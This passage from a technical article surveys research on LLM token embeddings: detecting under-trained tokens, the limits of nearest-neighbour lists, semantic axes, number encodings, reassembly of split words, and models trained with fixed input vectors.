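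Tang and colleagues tested ten models by asking them to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They call a token faulty if the model fails any of the three tasks. By this definition, 11.9 per cent of the vocabulary is faulty in Qwen3.8-27B, 13.2 per cent in GLM-4.7-Flash, 13.8 per cent in Gemma 4 31B and 19.5 per cent in an older Mistral model. Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 faulty tokens, about 40 times the number Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary size.

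Most of these tokens can't be under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense. Between 15 and 29 per cent of them fail only the counting task, which a model can get wrong even for a token it has seen millions of times. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 15,878 faulty tokens, over 25 per cent fewer than the 8-billion version, although both use the same tokenizer. The test therefore measures both how well a model learned a token's embedding row and what the model can do with the token.

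Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that models of 2026 still have untrained rows. They examined the tokens for single bytes, the units from which UTF-8 builds every character, in four models (Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniCPM5-2B and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash). Thirteen of the 256 byte values cannot occur in valid UTF-8 text. In all four models, the input rows of exactly these thirteen tokens are still at their starting length, while those of all the other byte tokens are clearly trained. Zhang and colleagues did not count under-trained tokens in the rest of the vocabulary, so the share of ordinary tokens affected in these models is unknown.

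### Screening a neighbour list

To screen a list for under-trained tokens, we need to check both the token at its head and each neighbour. The quickest check uses only the tokenizer. We turn each token into text and tokenize that text again. If the result is a different token or several tokens, the original never arises from ordinary text, and its embedding row may be under-trained. This check catches the Command R emoji but misses tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which the tokenizer produces whenever the string occurs.

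The next check compares rows with some that are known to be untrained. Most vocabularies contain reserved placeholders or the thirteen impossible bytes, and many matrices have extra rows at the end that belong to no token and only pad the table to a convenient size. For the input matrix of an untied model, we compare lengths. Zhang and colleagues give typical values for three models:

| Model | Rows that were never trained | Ordinary tokens |
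|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 |

Within a model, the never-trained rows hardly vary in length. In Qwen3.8-27B, 99 per cent of them are shorter than 0.233, so a neighbour of that length is almost certainly untrained. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, 0.233 would be twelve times the length of an untrained row, so each model needs its own cut-off. If the developers applied no weight decay, as with the first version of OLMo, length may not separate trained rows from untrained ones, and Land and Bartolo used the output matrix instead.

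In an output or tied embedding matrix, we can look for under-trained tokens by averaging the rows known to be untrained and computing every token's cosine similarity with that average. *MUTANT* (2025) uses a version of this method to compare two tokenizers for Indian languages. It adds dummy tokens that never occur in the training text, averages their rows after training, and lists the nearest neighbours of the average. Any token on this list may be under-trained, so we should remove it from other neighbour lists.

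If the vectors leave it unclear whether a token is under-trained, we can ask the model to repeat it. We should first check that the prompt contains that token, because nearby characters can change how the string is split. A reader of the DeepSeek post pointed out that "\_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is one token by itself but five inside quotation marks, because the opening mark merges with the underscore. Quoting the string in the prompt therefore tests different tokens.

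Screening for under-trained tokens should come before centring. An untrained row counts as much towards the mean as the row for " the", so several thousand untrained rows can shift the mean towards their common direction. Leaving them out of the mean prevents this shift, and leaving them out of the candidates keeps them from appearing as neighbours.

### Rare tokens and absent ones

Discarding every token below a single frequency threshold, though simpler, would treat absent and rare tokens alike. An absent token's row contains no information about how the token is used, so its neighbours are meaningless. A rare token's row has had a few relevant updates, so its list may be noisy but partly right. GPT-2's " practition", for example, occurs only 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings such as "practitioneer", because " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens.

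Models also respond differently to the two kinds. Rumbelow and Watkins narrowed GPT-2's vocabulary to 374 tokens that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had trouble repeating, then divided them into 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. Many of the second group are fragments that the model completes, such as "bsite", which it repeats as "website". To do this, the model must have learned which word the fragment belongs to, so the fragment's neighbours may be informative, as those of "occer" would be. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3 treats "referentziak" as almost any word that suits the context, as an empty space or as a copy of the previous word. Because both kinds fail a repetition test, what the model produces instead is a better guide to whether a row is untrained than the failure alone.

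In GPT-2 small, rare and absent tokens can lie at opposite extremes of distance from the mean embedding. "quickShip" is among the closest tokens, at 1.53, and "inventoryQuantity" is among the farthest, at 5.23. Both appear to come from the code of shopping pages, and their token IDs are only four apart. A likely explanation is that the training text contained some of this code, where "inventoryQuantity" occurred as a whole token but "quickShip" was nearly always absorbed into "quickShipAvailable". A filter for tokens close to the mean would catch "quickShip" and miss "inventoryQuantity".

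Vector length has a similar limitation. It identifies rows that were never trained, but it doesn't reliably rank the others by frequency. Zhang and colleagues found that length rises with frequency only up to a point that differs between models, so a fairly short row can belong to a very common token. They recommend using length only for rough estimates within a single model.

A token's absence from a sample of text does not prove that it was absent from training. Three legal byte values never occurred in 540 megabytes of public text under Qwen3.8's tokenizer, but their rows in Qwen3.8-27B are well trained, so they must have occurred in its training text. When a model's training text is secret, a token's embedding row is therefore better evidence that the token was absent from training than a count from other text.

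In an untied model, whether a token counts as under-trained can also depend on which matrix is checked. A marker that opens every document is one of the most frequent inputs, but the model may never have to predict it. Jamba's start marker has a clearly trained row, yet the highest probability the model gave it in Land and Bartolo's prompts was about 1 in 100 million. Such a token can have meaningful neighbours in the input matrix but be close to untrained tokens in the output matrix, so screening for under-trained tokens has to use the same matrix as the neighbour list.

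## What the lists leave out

Even after screening, a neighbour list shows only which rows of the embedding matrix are closest overall. The matrix can also hold structure that does not affect this ranking. The list also leaves out the layers after the embedding lookup, where most of the model's computation happens.

### A property that neighbours do not share

Suppose a model represents each token with three numbers. The first is high for words about feelings, the second is high for words about nations, and the third is positive for pleasant words and negative for unpleasant ones.

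| Token | Vector | Cosine with " happy" |
|---|---|---|
| " happy" | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| " sad" | (3, 0, −1) | 0.80 |
| " peace" | (0, 3, 1) | 0.10 |
| " war" | (0, 3, −1) | −0.10 |

The sign of the third number in each row separates pleasant from unpleasant words perfectly, but the neighbour lists don't show this. The nearest neighbour of " happy" is " sad", and the nearest neighbour of " peace" is " war".

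The same can happen in a real matrix, where the property could lie along any direction. If it accounts for a share p of a vector's squared length, two tokens that differ only in its sign have

cosine with each other = 1 − 2p

cosine with the property's direction = +√p and −√p

If p is 1 per cent, the cosine between the two tokens is 0.98, so they are almost certainly nearest neighbours. Their cosines with the direction are 0.1 and −0.1. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, that is about six times the typical cosine between random vectors, so the property is easy to detect by projecting the tokens onto that direction.

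Antonyms are the obvious case, because they occur in similar contexts.

### Projecting words onto axes of meaning

Someone who knows which property to look for can find its direction by subtraction. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) did this for 28 scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, using the embedding matrices of Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one row from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to length 1 and averaged them. The subtraction cancels what the two antonyms have in common, including the shared offset and the topic that makes them neighbours. A word's position on the scale is the cosine between its row and the averaged difference.

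They compared these positions with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on the same scales. For 301 single-token words, the correlation between position and average rating ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale, so the rows account for about a tenth to a half of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation). Correlations for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 were somewhat weaker.

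The angles between the axes also match human judgement. People who rate something as soft tend to rate it as kind, and the axes for such scales tend to have higher cosines with each other. Across all pairs of axes in Gemma 3 12B, the cosine between two axes had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlation between the same two scales in the survey.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, which goes further than centring by rescaling the vectors so that they spread equally in all directions. Whitening lowered the correlations with human ratings by about 20 per cent on average. Corrections that spread cosines more evenly can therefore remove information about meaning too.

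Unlike a neighbour list, this method can find only properties that a researcher has thought of. Like the lists, it leaves out words that the tokenizer splits, because the embedding matrix has no row for them. This excluded 59 of the survey's 360 words. Kozlowski and colleagues did not compare the axes with neighbour lists, so it is unclear how often close neighbours differ on a scale.

### Number tokens

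Numbers allow a stricter check because they have definite properties, such as being odd or even. In GPT-2 medium, the neighbours of "56" include 57, 58, 54 and 55. All four are close to 56 in size, but two are odd, so the list gives no sign that the embedding rows encode whether a number is odd or even.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) looked for such patterns with a Fourier transform. The transform treats the rows for 0, 1, 2 and so on as a signal and measures how strongly it repeats at each interval. A pattern that repeats every two numbers separates odd from even, and one that repeats every ten follows the last digit. In GPT-2 XL and other models, a few intervals accounted for most of the signal.

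In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at intervals of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and in older word vectors such as GloVe. The same peaks appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, so a peak could reflect token frequency alone.

To tell the two possibilities apart, they trained several networks on the same web text and tested whether a linear classifier could predict a number's remainder from its embedding row. In the scores below, 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect.

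| Network | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent design) | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with added shortcut connections | 85 | 39 |

A score of 85 for the last digit means the classifier was right for about 87 per cent of numbers. The plain LSTM failed even though its peak at ten was larger than the Transformer's.

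A one-dimensional example, adapted from their proof, shows how this is possible. Place each number from 0 to 999 on a line at

position = last digit + B × (number of whole tens)

If B is 0.001, 57 is at 7.005, and its nearest neighbours are 47 and 67. If B is 20, 57 is at 107, and its nearest neighbours are 56 and 58. The pattern that repeats every ten numbers is equally strong in both cases, because it depends only on the last digit. But when B is 20, numbers with different last digits alternate along the line, and no linear classifier can get more than 10.9 per cent of the last digits right.

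A real row has hundreds of dimensions, so it can encode size and last digit in different directions. A number's nearest neighbours can then be numbers of similar size, while a classifier can still recover its last digit from the row. This appears to be common, since Fu and colleagues report near-perfect classification of remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in released models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

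They also changed the training text to find out where the readable structure comes from. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn according to frequency, the peaks remained but the last-digit score fell to chance. Moving runs of numbers from one document to another lowered the score from 85 to 29. Cutting the text into windows of two tokens gave a score of 41, so adjacent tokens alone provide about half of the effect, and wider context supplies much of the rest. This fits the account of why tokens become neighbours, but here context shapes a direction that the neighbour list may not reveal.

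### How the layers assemble split words

Some relations are missing from the embedding rows and appear only after the layers have combined several tokens. The row for "ts" is the same whether the fragment ends "cats" or "boats", so its neighbours cannot depend on the word it appears in.

In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan, Oren and colleagues tested whether a model's layers recover a word from its pieces. They took words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and cut them at random into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". They gave the model the pieces after 100 tokens of the original text. At each of the 32 layers, they looked for the row of the input matrix that best matched the hidden state at the last piece. If the model had reassembled the word, this would be the row for "cats".

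The match was rarely correct in the first few layers. The success rate rose to a peak of more than 80 per cent at layer 15, and for 93.2 per cent of the words the match was correct in at least one layer. Ranking by cosine gave similar results. Leaving out the preceding text did too, so the model was not simply predicting the word from context. When a typing error caused the split, the rate at the best layer was about 40 per cent. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi-6B showed similar trends.

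Words that never had a token of their own need a different test, because the input matrix has no row for them. Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state of such a word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model wrote out all the pieces correctly for 64 per cent of the words with states from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4 per cent with a state from at least one layer. This shows that the last piece's state contains enough information to identify the word, but the state could be recording the earlier pieces rather than representing the word as a unit.

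Another experiment gives better evidence that the model uses the assembled word. Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital, and it answered correctly 88 per cent of the time. They then deleted the updates in which the model's feedforward blocks, which process each position separately, added something close to the whole name. This affected about 5 per cent of the layers. Accuracy fell to 41 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when they deleted the same number of updates at random.

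Later layers also seem to sharpen the meanings of words. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) repeated the comparison with human ratings using hidden states from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. It could include all 360 words because a hidden state can represent a word of several tokens. Correlations on the 32 scales ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8, with a higher maximum than for the static rows. The two studies used different words and scales, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

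### Models that start from meaningless vectors

If the layers can supply this much meaning, a model might work with input vectors that contain none. Bochkov (2025) tested this in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*. He drew each token's characters as a black-and-white image, scaled it to a fixed square and compressed it to 1,024 numbers. These numbers were the token's vector and stayed unchanged throughout training. In a plot that places similar vectors close together, the tokens clustered by length. Other models of the same design learned their vectors in the usual way.

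The models had 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens of text in English, Russian and Chinese. A 0.5-billion-parameter model with picture vectors had almost the same training loss curve as its ordinary counterpart. The model learned even with images of random noise, but 5 to 10 times more slowly.

Bochkov goes further and suggests that learning both the form and the meaning of tokens in one matrix interferes with reasoning. His evidence is from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, on which the model with picture vectors scored 22.29 and its ordinary counterpart 11.37. But each question has four options, so guessing would score 25. Both models scored below that, so the gap between them is not evidence of better reasoning, and may come from how they format or choose their answers. The study is also small and has a single author, and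 its training data included questions from two of the other benchmarks it reports, ARC and CommonsenseQA.

His later experiments are more careful. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), Bochkov replaced the pictures with each token's ID number in binary. Sixteen binary digits are enough to distinguish 65,536 tokens, and repeating them 64 times fills a vector of 1,024 numbers. He trained models of about half a billion parameters three times with these codes and three times with learned vectors. The average perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 2.36 with the codes and 2.44 with learned vectors. This difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same model, so the codes did about as well as the learned vectors.

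A larger test in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) found a drawback. Bochkov trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, one with learned input vectors and four with variants of the binary code.

| Test | Guessing | Learned vectors | Fixed codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest ending) | 25% | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% |
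| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50% | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% |
| LAMBADA (predict a passage's last word) | near 0% | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% |
| MMLU | 25% | 25.3% | 24.7–26.1% |

Models with learned vectors scored 1 to 6 percentage points higher on the first three tests. Even the code model with an extra layer, which replaced most of the removed parameters, scored lower than they did. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gaps on HellaSwag and LAMBADA are several times the tests' margins of error. On MMLU, all five models scored at about chance, which is another reason to discount the 2025 result.

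The codes carry some information, because a BPE token's ID number roughly indicates how common the token is. More importantly, the models in both 2026 papers still learned an output vector for every token. The results therefore show that a model can learn a fair amount of language without meaningful neighbours in its input matrix, but not that it could do so without any learned token vectors.

### The case for the lists

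Static vectors still matter in an ordinary model, because the input row is the only information the layers receive about which token is at a given position. If two tokens had identical input rows, replacing one with the other in any text would not change the model's output. The placeholder tokens in MiniCPM5-2B are an example, since their input rows are all zeros.

Training also produces meaningful neighbours when it can change the rows. Bochkov himself plotted the learned vectors of Mistral Nemo and found that numbers, professions and animals each tended to group together, though most of the plot had no visible structure. In the 2026 comparison, learned rows improved the scores. The rows also seem to matter in Llama 2, where the hidden state for a word that the layers have assembled from pieces resembles the whole word's static row.

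Some of the best evidence comes from moving rows between models or changing them, then measuring the effect. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that models trained from scratch on addition were less accurate than pre-trained ones, and that giving them only the pre-trained token vectors fixed this. According to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), rows that depart from the repeating pattern explain some of a model's arithmetic errors, and shifting those rows onto the pattern made the model more accurate.

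In a similar experiment with words, Kozlowski and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 models to associate a word such as "winter" with either "kind" or "cruel". They then moved the word's embedding row towards "beautiful" by 35 per cent of its length, restored the original length and repeated the prompt. The answers shifted towards "kind". Across all pairs of scales, moving a word along one scale shifted the answers on the other more when the cosine between their axes was higher. For the most closely aligned pairs, the shift averaged about 10 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and less in the larger models.

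If the row and the axis are at right angles, this edit turns the row by about 19 degrees. Hu's edit of Qwen3-8B turned each row by 8 degrees and removed most links between neighbours without making the text less fluent, but Hu did not test what the model associated with each word. The results are therefore compatible. A model can write fluently after losing many of its closest pairs, while its judgement of a word still depends on the direction of the word's row.

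### From "neighbours" to "similar"

Closeness alone does not show that a model represents two tokens as similar, though readers of neighbour lists usually infer that it does. Bochkov fixed his picture vectors before training began, so two tokens of the same length could be neighbours, but their closeness would not be evidence of what the model learned. In an ordinary model, training has moved the rows, so the inference is more reasonable, though still weaker than the word "neighbour" suggests.

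One reason is that most neighbours are not very close. For vectors scaled to length 1,

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine)

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between nearest neighbours averages 0.34, which corresponds to a distance of 1.15, compared with about 1.41 for unrelated tokens. The typical nearest neighbour is therefore about four fifths as far away as an unrelated token, which is easily far enough for the first layer to treat a token and its nearest neighbour differently.

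Even very close rows can lead to different behaviour if the difference between them matters for the task. The model has to give different answers to "56 + 1" and "57 + 1", and to continue a story differently after " happy" than after " sad". The list is evidence that two tokens are similar in some respect, but it doesn't show which. The similarity may be in size for numbers, in topic for antonyms, and in sentence position for "-ly" adverbs.

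A fragment's neighbours may also be a poor guide to how the model treats it in a particular word, even if they are accurate for its static embedding row, because that row is only a starting point that the model soon replaces. Once Llama 2 has processed "ca" and "ts" through half its layers, the state at "ts" usually resembles "cats".

Testing the inference directly would require changing the embedding matrix. If X and Y are similar for the model, replacing X's row with Y's should change the model's output less than replacing it with the row of a random token of similar frequency. The experiments on meaning axes come close, but they moved rows along chosen directions rather than replacing them with neighbouring rows.

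### From "not neighbours" to "not represented"

A token's absence from a list is even weaker evidence that it is unrelated. Spelling variants and hubs can crowd related tokens out of a short list, and the full ranking can still hide a shared property. If two otherwise unrelated tokens share a property that accounts for 1 per cent of each embedding's squared length, it adds only 0.01 to their cosine similarity. That is far below Llama 3.1 8B's chance level of 0.08, although a classifier could easily find the property.

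Linear classifiers can identify writing systems in mT5's embeddings, even though its neighbour lists mix scripts. Other relations may exist only in the hidden states, like the translations missing from XLM-R's input lists. In the models with binary codes, neighbours are tokens whose ID numbers share many binary digits. If relations missing from the lists were also missing from the model, such a model would represent no relations between words at all, which is very hard to believe given its scores on HellaSwag and LAMBADA.

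More sophisticated tests can fail in the same way. Fu and colleagues found that linear classifiers did little better than chance at predicting a number's remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9. But *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* used a probe based on sine waves to recover the exact number from its row, with near-perfect accuracy in several other models. The exact number determines every remainder, so those rows contained the remainders, whether or not a linear classifier could have extracted them. The probe worked less well on OLMo 2 32B, whose number rows do not follow the usual pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the approach to every layer of six models and finds none in which the probe is consistently worse than the alternatives.

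Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6 per cent of words their prompt never recovered may have no representation in the model. That is possible, but the prompt required the model to write out every piece of the word from one inserted vector. A word could fail this test and still influence the model's predictions when it appears in ordinary text.

A successful probe has the opposite limitation, since it shows that the probe can extract the information but not that the model uses it. The number rows that improved arithmetic and the edited rows that changed word associations are stronger evidence of use, because in both cases the model's behaviour changed.
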